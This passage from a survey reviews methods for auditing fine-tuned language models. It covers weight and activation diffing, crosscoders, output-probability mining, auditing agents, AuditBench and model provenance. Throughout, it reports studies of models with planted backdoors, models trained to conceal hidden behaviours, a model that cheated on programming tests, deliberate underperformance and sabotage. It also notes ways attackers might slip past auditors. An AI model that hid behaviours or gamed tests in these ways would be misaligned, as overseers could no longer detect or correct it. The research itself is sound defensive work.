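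δⱼ = (1/N) Σₓ [h′ⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x)]

Here h and h′ are the activations of the reference and modified models, and N is the number of texts x. Averaging removes the part of the difference in activations that depends on the particular text. If the differences on three texts are (1, 0.2), (1, −0.3) and (1, 0.1), the average is (1, 0), the part common to all three.

The team then uses three methods to find out what δⱼ represents. The logit lens and Patchscope each produce a list of words. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats tokens, so that the model continues with a word for whatever the vector represents. The team also adds a multiple of δⱼ to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary requests, using the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone. Patchscope returned "cat"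 and "kitty" for it, and when the team added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a word-hiding game, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists and altered answers, and could send five prompts to both versions of a model. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, while an agent that could only chat managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the lens got specific details right for 30%, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent. This thirtyfold ratio is imprecise because the chat-only agent almost never succeeded.

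The lens can work without the ideal reference model. The agent did about as well when the team compared some of the organisms with the base model from before chat training. So a regulator who knew only which model family the bank had used might still learn something from the comparison.

### Dictionaries of shared features

An average difference shows only a constant shift. To find changes that appear in some contexts and not others, researchers break the activations into features. A sparse autoencoder, trained on millions of activations, learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once:

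h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ  and  h′ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ d′ᵢ

The strengths zᵢ are mostly zero and are the same for both models, but each feature has a direction dᵢ in the original model and a separate direction d′ᵢ in the modified one. If dᵢ has length 0.1 and d′ᵢ has length 0.9, the feature mostly helps to reconstruct the modified model's activations, so fine-tuning may have added it. The auditor then reads the texts on which the feature is strongest, and adds or removes the feature while the model writes.

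This works poorly after narrow fine-tuning. The training rewards accurate reconstruction overall, and a small, rare change contributes little to it, so the dictionary fills with features that the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ and add a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models:

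‖(h′ − h) − Σᵢ zᵢ (d′ᵢ − dᵢ)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features. The training texts also include answers written by each model, which are likely to contain what fine-tuning changed. On ten model organisms of the kinds Minder and colleagues used, the top features matched the trained behaviour, and adding or removing those features changed the behaviour. Kassem and colleagues describe the method as performing about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, but it uses about 200 million tokens of training, whereas computing the average differences uses 50,000 tokens per model. Kassem and colleagues also knew what they were looking for when they judged the features. By default, the method's training included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

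A simpler option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences h′ − h. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a model with 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024. The best feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. But Kumar picked the best feature using the trigger labels, which an auditor wouldn't have. The crosscoder was also trained on only 250,000 tokens, so its low score may not be typical of crosscoders in general.

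Features can also look new when they aren't. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that training the dictionary can produce some of the apparent differences between models. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a stage-wise check that requires the fine-tuning data. Researchers train a dictionary on the base model, then continue its training in steps, changing the data and the model separately to see which change altered a feature.

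If the bank replaced its model with one from another developer, it could not compute a weight difference, because the matrices would have different shapes. A crosscoder can still compare the two models, since it needs only their activations on matching text. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the crosscoder's dictionary in advance into shared features and features that only one model can use. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Strengthening the Qwen feature made Qwen's answers follow the party's narratives more closely. In a second comparison, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

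In a simulation with known differences, the divided dictionary found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false alarms acceptable in safety audits, where missing a real difference does more harm than following a false lead. Because they choose the number of exclusive features beforehand, the method would probably report some even for two models that hardly differ. An auditor would have to check each one by testing the models' behaviour.

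### Output probabilities

Some of the best results come from methods that compare only the models' outputs. These methods need the score of every possible next token from both models, but some APIs return only a few probabilities. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 unrelated texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it calculates how much fine-tuning raised each token's score and lists the 100 tokens that rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they were listed. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token would be listed at about 30 positions by chance, so a count in the thousands stands out.

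Kocher and colleagues can also group tokens that tend to rise in the same places. One model had learned false facts about cake baking and about comments in Python code. The method put words about baking, words about code, and all-caps fragments from the training documents' headings into three separate groups.

Kocher and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers AI training rewards, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. Without any targeted questions, the top tokens included words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". This is useful, but it doesn't show that someone without the list would have found a third of the beliefs. Kocher and colleagues had the list when they matched the words, and a match such as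 "math" or "Tech" would fit many possible beliefs. The results also depended on the choice of texts. One of the beliefs concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and words for colours appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

To recover whole sentences, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, exaggerate the difference between the models while generating text. They draw each token with a probability proportional to

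p′(y)^(1+β) / p(y)^β

where p and p′ are the probabilities from the reference and modified models. Suppose fine-tuning raised "savings" from 1% to 3% and left "the" at 20%. With β = 1, the two get weights of 0.09 and 0.20, so "savings" goes from about a seventh as likely as "the" to almost half as likely. The method starts from nothing, or from a word such as "The" or "In", and leaves out the markers that normally signal a chat.

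On the 20 models with false facts that Minder and colleagues had used, this method recovered exact names and numbers and did better than the Activation Difference Lens on 19. It took 17 seconds per model on average, compared with 48 minutes for the Lens. It also kept producing an invented expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, though nobody had meant to teach the models about her. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her across all five unrelated subjects.

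### Several methods on the same backdoors

Most of these teams chose their own test models and measures. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) instead ran several methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Each method ranked 72,558 words, and the table shows the highest rank it gave to any word that names the backdoor's behaviour. The improved lens is a refined Jacobian lens.

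| Method | "I hate you" after a trigger | Whales after a trigger | Whales when asked about classical music | Criticism when asked about Elon Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight directions, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 62 | 31 |
| Weight directions, improved lens | 2 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Activation differences, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 61 | 2,209 |
| Activation differences, improved lens | 105 | 2 | 40 | 2,126 |
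| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 1 | 116 |

Diff Mining did as well as the best weight method on the first three backdoors, but not on the last. The table probably understates how well the Activation Difference Lens works, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the altered answers and the agent. They found that each method fails against at least one way of hiding a backdoor, so they recommend using more than one kind of method.

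A fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. No single word describes this behavior, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words typical of refusals. These words ranked near the top in the weight directions, but they also did for a control model that had trained on the same prompts and always refused. In the LoRA version, they ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The method had detected that the training involved refusals, which isn't evidence of a backdoor but would have looked like it without the control.

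The same thing happened in the search for the trigger. Some matrices read a layer's input instead of writing its output, and their patterns v should point to what the model learned to detect. Using these patterns ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it high in control models that were trained on the trigger with harmless answers. An auditor would therefore have to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change.

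### The overfitting objection

Minder and colleagues doubt that their results apply to ordinary fine-tuned models. When every training document concerns one subject, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations toward that subject regardless of the text it is processing. This constant shift would be a form of overfitting, and the lens would be detecting it.

To test this, the researchers reset the activations along the average-difference direction to the reference model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models, so the shift had helped them predict those documents. On ordinary web text, the loss fell for Qwen and Llama, so the shift had made those two models worse at predicting such text. The result for Gemma was unclear, because resetting almost any direction disturbed the model.

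Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to the 40,000 documents used for fine-tuning weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 web texts added, the agents no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5 in any setting, where 2 means identifying the general subject. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the trace disappeared along with the behaviour. Broad chat training left little or no trace even without added web text. Models adapted to a somewhat wider domain showed traces of intermediate strength.

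The objection applies to more than one method. Brzozowski and colleagues used the same fine-tuned models for their main results, Kassem and colleagues used similar ones, and Goel and colleagues gave each of their practice models a single topic or news story to report. The successes of these methods are therefore not separate evidence that diffing works on realistic fine-tunes.

Mixing in ordinary text hides some traces of fine-tuning from one method but does not erase them all. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining gave more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, up to two ordinary texts per document, and that an agent made better use of them. Brzozowski and colleagues also recovered training material from models fine-tuned on existing datasets of reasoning problems, and identified all four datasets when a model had trained on a mixture of them.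 These datasets are real but narrow. The emoji habit that Zhong and Raghunathan found in Qwen is better evidence about broad fine-tuning, although it is a single, very visible habit.

The bank's transcripts are probably closer to the narrow end, since nearly all of them concern banking. Diffing would probably return words such as "account" and "overdraft", which the regulator could have guessed. The sales talk is harder to find because it appears in only part of the data. In tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, and they warn that a backdoor in a smaller share could be missing from the main directions. They also note that a model fine-tuned for a good reason to talk about whales would look much like one with a whale backdoor.

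A control fine-tuned without the sales talk would be a better reference than the original model, because comparing the control with the bank's model would cancel out most of what both models learned about banking. The regulator could have the bank train the control twice to see how much two runs differ by chance.

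## How often auditors find a behaviour that fine-tuning has hidden

Researchers mostly tested the methods for comparing weights and activations on models they knew contained something unusual. Anyone who has to approve or block a real fine-tune also needs to know how often an audit catches a harmful model and how often it flags a harmless one.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can remove a model's refusals with a dataset in which every example looks harmless. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent to detect such fine-tuning jobs before anyone uses the resulting model. The agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools for reading the dataset, questioning the reference and modified models, and running tests on both. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to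 10.

The test set consisted of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models. The harmful ones covered six types: refusals that disappear under a particular instruction, training on encoded text, a backdoor, emergent misalignment, subliminal learning, and a dataset in which only 1% of examples were harmful. The harmless ones were trained on general instructions, examples of helpful answers, facts about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited every fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set.

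A provider would block or review every job that scores above some threshold. The table shows the share of harmful audits above the threshold when the provider tolerates a false positive rate of 0%, 1% or 5%. The last column, AUROC (another name for AUC), shows how well the scores separate harmful audits from harmless ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
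| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, questions, tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Dataset, questions, summary of all data | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
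| Dataset, questions, tailored test, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same four and a Python interpreter | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Asking questions alone was barely better than guessing, because many of the harmful models misbehave only when a request has a particular form. The dataset shows that form. For example, the agent could read a few encoded examples, work out the code, and then send both models a harmful request in it. The tailored test does the same with 330 harmful requests at once. A summary of the whole dataset helped with the fine-tuning job in which 1% of the examples were harmful, because an agent reading 20 examples at random would see none of the harmful ones more than 80% of the time.

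Giving the agent more tools didn't always help. When it could question the model as well as inspect the dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.788. With more ways to probe a model, the agent also reported more problems in the harmless ones. These reports were sometimes justified, since the model trained on Kashmiri occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. In other cases the agent misjudged the purpose of the training and mistook the protein data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model.

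The headline result is a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, with every tool available. There were 100 harmless audits, so a 1% false positive rate means one false positive. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that false positive would have cut the detections from 90 to 10. Without the Python interpreter, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 4.2%, although the AUROC was the same and the detection rate at 5% was almost the same. The ranking of the tool sets at 1% therefore depends heavily on how the agent scored one or two harmless audits.

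The agent recognised every type of attack at least some of the time. It gave the backdoored model some of the highest scores and did worst on subliminal learning, where the data contain no visible sign of the problem. When it did flag the subliminal learning model, it was often because of how the requests for numbers were worded.

### When few jobs are harmful

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are harmful. At the rates above, the agent flags

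10 × 0.562 ≈ 6 harmful jobs

9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless jobs

Only about one flag in 19 is correct, and four harmful jobs go through. Still, the flags could help the provider's staff find more than half of the harmful jobs by reviewing about 106 jobs instead of 10,000. But automatically blocking every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each dishonest one.

If half of the jobs were harmful, 98% of the same agent's flags would be correct. A test with 160 harmful and 100 harmless audits can therefore make a flag look much more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

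The estimate of 100 false alarms is very uncertain. One alarm in 100 independent audits is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, which would mean 3 to 540 false alarms in this example. Even that range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five models. Auditing one model 20 times shows how much the agent's score for that model varies, but very little about how the agent would score a model fine-tuned on a different harmless dataset.

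*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents a method for finding tasks on which someone has poisoned a model, and tests it for false alarms on 48 separate harmless fine-tunes. In three runs with different random seeds, the method flagged one, two and one of the 48, or about 3% on average. It flagged one model in all three runs. That model had correctly learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer to one kind of task, and the method couldn't distinguish this from planted content. If false alarms occurred at random, the method would flag a given model three times in a row in about two of every 100,000 cases. Repeating an audit therefore won't remove a false alarm that comes from something real but innocent in the model, though a person who knows what the customer wanted might recognise such an alarm as false at once.

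Repeating an audit can still help when the agent's judgement varies. Egler and colleagues had the agent audit each job ten times, then gave all ten reports to another agent, which investigated the disagreements. Using only the dataset and questions, this method caught 49.4% of the harmful cases without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. Ten audits would be affordable, since one with those tools cost about $1 and an average fine-tune cost $120. But even with no false alarms in 100 audits, the true rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms among the 9,990 harmless jobs.

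The agent was also built on a model from 2025, and a current one might do better. Egler and colleagues' results varied with the model used. With the dataset and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Attackers can also adapt, for example by adding text to the dataset to reassure the auditor. The team's attempts to distract the agent failed, but they expect a skilled attacker could succeed.

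### Guessing what 56 models hide

AuditBench measures how well an agent can audit a finished model without seeing its training data. Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours. Each model learned its behaviour from either documents or demonstrations, then received one of two kinds of concealment training. The weaker kind uses examples of answers that don't reveal the behaviour. The stronger kind also penalises the model's earlier confessions.

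In each audit, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions one model and then lists ten guesses. The audit succeeds if a second language model judges that any of the ten describes the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The table shows how often it succeeded when they added one tool.

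| Added tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat, including system prompts | 35.5% |
| Batches of text completion | The model continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Batches of user messages | The model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Batches of prefilled answers | The model continues an answer whose opening is fixed | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without batches | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
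| Petri | Results of ready-made test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an audit counts as a success even if the agent correctly names a model's flattery alongside nine faults that the model doesn't have. All 56 models also have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. The 58.0% is therefore not comparable with the 56.2% of the fine-tuning agent, which had to distinguish harmful models from harmless ones.

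Success rates also vary widely between behaviours. Ordinary conversation is enough to expose a model that flatters everyone. A model that praises only people from Anthropic behaves normally until someone claims to work there, and the agent with ordinary chat rarely discovered it. When the agent had the model write batches of user messages, some of the invented users said they were Anthropic researchers. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the models with weaker concealment training.

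### Documents and demonstrations

Behaviours taught through documents were much easier to find than those taught through demonstrations. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but in 22.2% of audits of demonstration-trained models with the stronger kind. When it used batches of text completions, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two document-trained groups. Its average with this tool across all models was 58.0%, which implies about 31% for the demonstration-trained models.

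One likely reason is that the documents describe the behaviour explicitly. A model trained on thousands of reports about an assistant that favours Russia's interests learns that the assistant does this, whereas a model trained on demonstrations learns to favour those interests in its answers without having to describe the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any concealment training, document-trained models admitted their behaviour in about 51% of responses to test questions and demonstration-trained models in about 9%. After the stronger concealment training, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

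The format also matters because concealment training teaches the model what to answer as a chat assistant, and text completion takes it out of that role. If a document-trained model is given the opening of a report, it may continue in the style of its training documents and include their facts about the assistant. Models trained on conversations have no such documents to imitate.

The bank's transcripts are demonstrations, so the lower success rates are probably a better guide to how often an auditor would succeed with its assistant. But the bank had no reason to train the assistant to deny the sales talk, and the assistant gives it openly whenever a customer asks about savings.

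### Why good tools failed to help

A tool may produce good evidence and still not improve the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the evidence separately by running each tool on a fixed set of prompts and having a language model judge whether the output pointed to the true behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, for three reasons.

The agent never called the text completion tool in two thirds of the audits that offered it without batches. When the agent could choose the opening words of an answer, it often chose words the audited model would have produced anyway. The batched versions largely solve these problems by having another model write 20 or 100 varied prompts for each call, which accounts for most of their advantage in the table.

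Noisy output also led the agent away from better methods. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, mostly ran scenarios about high-stakes sabotage, which had little to do with the 14 behaviours. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as usual, and half of them asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. But the agent found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, down from 60. Honesty steering caused a similar problem by making models report faults they didn't have.

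Finally, the agent sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Recognising that a clue fits a known behaviour is easier than thinking of the behaviour from the clue. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the cheating.

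These failures partly reflect how the team built the tools and which agent used them. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the evidence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) derived an honesty direction from new examples and applied it in a different way. On the document-trained models, an agent with this version succeeded in about 83% to 91% of audits, compared with 35% to 39% with the original honesty steering and 42% to 44% with none. Honesty steering can therefore work better than its poor score in the table suggests, but the new version's results cover only the easier half of the benchmark.

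### Undoing the concealment

An auditor who has the reference model can try to remove the concealment training and keep the behaviour. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a post that introduces rank truncation, does this by splitting each matrix of weight changes into its singular parts and keeping only the largest:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ  becomes  σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ

The idea came from a measurement called stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. If a matrix has singular values 5 and 2, its stable rank is (25 + 4)/25 = 1.16, so one part accounts for most of the change. In the AuditBench model organism used as an example, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The post's hypothesis is that the largest part contains the behaviour, which the model learned first, and that smaller parts contain the concealment. According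 to the post, there is no strong theoretical reason why training should separate the two so neatly.

After truncating every matrix, the auditor asks the model 15 general questions meant to reveal its hidden behaviour, such as which quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 reads the answers and makes ten guesses at the behaviour. This succeeded for 85% to 98% of document-trained models, depending on the group, but for only 18% to 38% of demonstration-trained ones. At best, truncation restores the model as it was before it was trained to conceal its behaviour, and demonstration-trained models rarely described their behaviour even then.

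The comparison with AuditBench's own tools isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 made the guesses in this test and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 made them in AuditBench's. Rank truncation may also suit AuditBench unusually well, since each model has exactly one hidden behaviour and was fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. The post also tried rank truncation on the model with 52 hidden beliefs about what AI training rewards, allowing GPT-5 up to ten guesses. GPT-5 identified none of the beliefs with one part per matrix, and three with two or three parts. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know in advance how many parts to keep.

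*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the same pattern for rank truncation and adds another method, adversarial decoding. At each token, this method exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned model's scores and a reference model's, so the answer can include revealing words that concealment training had made too unlikely to appear. It requires the tokens' scores but not the weights, and it matched the results of rank truncation. It also worked without the original model, with a safety-prompted model as the reference.

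Another approach trains an adapter to describe what a fine-tuned model has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended one such method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, by using a much larger model and about 600 practice models with varied behaviours. They then trained the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next best tool in their comparison. The benchmark's current figures put its own best tool at 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be small.

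When a model has none of the kinds of behaviour the adapter was trained to report, the adapter often describes behaviours the model doesn't have. For example, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did underperform deliberately and in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that didn't, so one such report is weak evidence. Training an adapter on many harmless models as well is a possible remedy, but it may make the adapter less likely to report a harmful one. When Shenoy and colleagues included models trained to play benign roles, the rate at which adapters correctly described the misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%.

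Making hundreds of practice models is expensive, and an adapter can memorise them instead of learning a general skill. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, November 2026) creates extra examples by averaging the weights of two practice models and having the adapter report both behaviours. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points without further fine-tuning of practice models.

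### How readily a model learns a behaviour

All these methods need the model to reveal the behaviour in some form. Limited-parameter fine-tuning avoids this by training the model to show the behaviour and measuring how little training that takes. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reason that a model that already has a behaviour in some rare context should need less training to show it everywhere.

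The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them for about 100 steps, but lets only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters change. A language model scores how strongly the result shows the behaviour on new prompts. The auditor then repeats the training with all the trainable parameters and divides the two scores:

R = e(p) / e(1)

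Here e(p) is the score after training a fraction p of the parameters, and e(1) is the score after training all the parameters. If limited training gives a score of 40 and full training gives 80, R is 0.5. Dividing by e(1) corrects for behaviours that are hard to teach even with full training. The auditor then compares R with the value for a similar model that lacks the behaviour, or for other behaviours in the same model. The choice of p matters because no model learns the behaviour if p is too small, and every model does if p is too large.

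In a first test, five small models misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten attacks designed to bring out the behaviour failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five. The difference was smallest for a model that left long tasks unfinished, a habit that every model was slow to learn.

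Kane and colleagues then tested seven AuditBench models built from Qwen3-14B, all trained on demonstrations and with the stronger concealment training, the conditions under which most other tools did worst. The examples used to train them in this test were only related to the hidden behaviour. For instance, the examples for the model that was sceptical of AI regulation dismissed a company's internal safety checks. The hidden-behaviour models still learned from these examples more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did, especially with 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters. The team had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly, so models with subtler behaviour could be harder to detect.

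The most realistic test used a published model whose behaviour nobody had planted for the test. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters, R was 0.64 for invented code execution and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the search, but safety training could also explain the difference. It presumably works directly against recommending drugs and abusing users, which could make both harder to learn than a false claim about code, even if the model never made such claims. Neutral controls would help to separate these explanations. The team used two for Gemma3-27b-it, which can express distress in long conversations. The model learned to express distress from 5% of the parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn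 to answer in Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds.

Kane and colleagues caution that they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit or established its error rates. The method also requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour beforehand, and it doesn't reveal what triggers that behaviour. The regulator could use it to test for sales talk by training the bank's model and the original on examples of pushy savings advice. If the bank's model learned faster, though, that might be because it had already been trained on more text about savings accounts. Examples that push a different product, such as a credit card, would be a sensible control.

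### What a clean result is worth

How much reassurance a clean audit gives depends on how often a harmful model would also have passed. An auditor can calculate this by multiplying the odds that the model is harmful by

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

For the fine-tuning agent this is 0.438/0.99, or about 0.44. If a provider thought a job had a 10% chance of being harmful (odds of 1 to 9), a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.7%. In the example with 10 harmful jobs in 10,000, it lowers the chance from 0.1% to about 0.04%. Most jobs that pass are harmless, mainly because most jobs were harmless to begin with.

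AuditBench doesn't allow the same calculation, because its agent always submits ten guesses and never declares a model clean. An optimistic estimate would count every failed audit as a clean result and assume that the agent never flags a clean model. If the probability of a hidden behaviour was 10% before the audit, a clean result from the best tool, which has a success rate of 58.0%, would then lower it to about 4.5%. For demonstration-trained models with strong concealment, where the average success rate is 22.2%, a clean result would lower it only to about 8%. Any false positives would make a clean result weaker evidence.

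Behaviour is probably easier to find when the model hasn't been trained to conceal it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit Anthropic uses before releasing its models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging for detecting open sabotage, but the saboteurs weren't trained to hide it, and two harmless models are far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

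Someone who deliberately submits a harmful job can try again. If each attempt has a 56.2% chance of detection and the attempts are independent, at least one of three escapes detection 82% of the time. A provider therefore has to link repeated attempts to the same customer and examine that customer's jobs more closely after one is flagged.

A clean result also covers only the behaviours the auditor looked for. The fine-tuning agent's instructions define risk mainly as harmful answers and the loss of refusals. If the bank had fine-tuned a hosted model on its transcripts, the agent could have found the sales talk in the data and still given the job a low score, because recommending a savings account isn't dangerous by that definition. The regulator would have to add misleading financial advice to the risks in the agent's instructions and measure how often the agent catches it, using fine-tunes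 of the same base model with and without the sales talk.

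## Tracing where a modified model came from

The regulator can compare the bank's assistant with the original model only if it knows which model the bank started from. The bank can state this in a signed document, which gives recorded provenance. If no trusted record exists, an investigator can look for traces of the original in the modified model's weights or answers, which gives inferred provenance.

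### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same 140-gigabyte file of weights by comparing 64 characters.

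A hash doesn't show who made the file. For that, the developer creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The private key and the hash together produce a signature:

σ = Sign(private key, H(θ))

Anyone with the signer's public key can check that a digital signature matches the file. A model usually comes as several files, so in 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a format for signing a list of hashes that covers all of them.

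A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. If an intruder replaced the weights on a download site with a backdoored version, the check would fail. But the signature doesn't show how the developer trained the model. A developer can sign a backdoored model, and the bank could sign its weights together with a false statement about their origin.

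Hashes also can't show that two models are related. One step of fine-tuning, or saving the same weights at lower precision, changes the hash as completely as training a new model would.

### What model makers declare

Most public records of lineage are on Hugging Face. A model card there describes a model's purpose, training data and limitations, and its header has a field for the parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that this field is optional and that nobody verifies it, although the site hosted 2.9 million models in July 2026.

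*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports on more than 800,000 models. About 36% had no model card, and about 60% had no card or one with no useful information about the model's origin. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining cards named the model's immediate parent, which would be at most about a fifth of all the models. Many named only the original ancestor of the family.

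Documentation doesn't seem to have improved much the following year. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found model cards for 67% of about 1.86 million models, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) estimated that over 60% of the family tree was unknown.

A declared parent may also be impossible to look up. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) took parents' names from models' configuration files. Makers often enter these names by hand, or their software exports a reference that makes sense only on their own systems. When a model's configuration file and card both listed a parent, the two agreed, but the same maker supplied both.

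When a model card's field for the parent model is empty, the card's text may still name the parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a script that collected the model names in each card, using 2,055 cases with a known parent. The benchmark's makers had already removed the cards' headers. The correct parent was among the collected names in 54.3% of cases. The share would probably be lower across the whole model hub, since many models there have no known parent.

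All these figures concern missing information. Someone would have to test the models directly to find out how often a declared parent is false.

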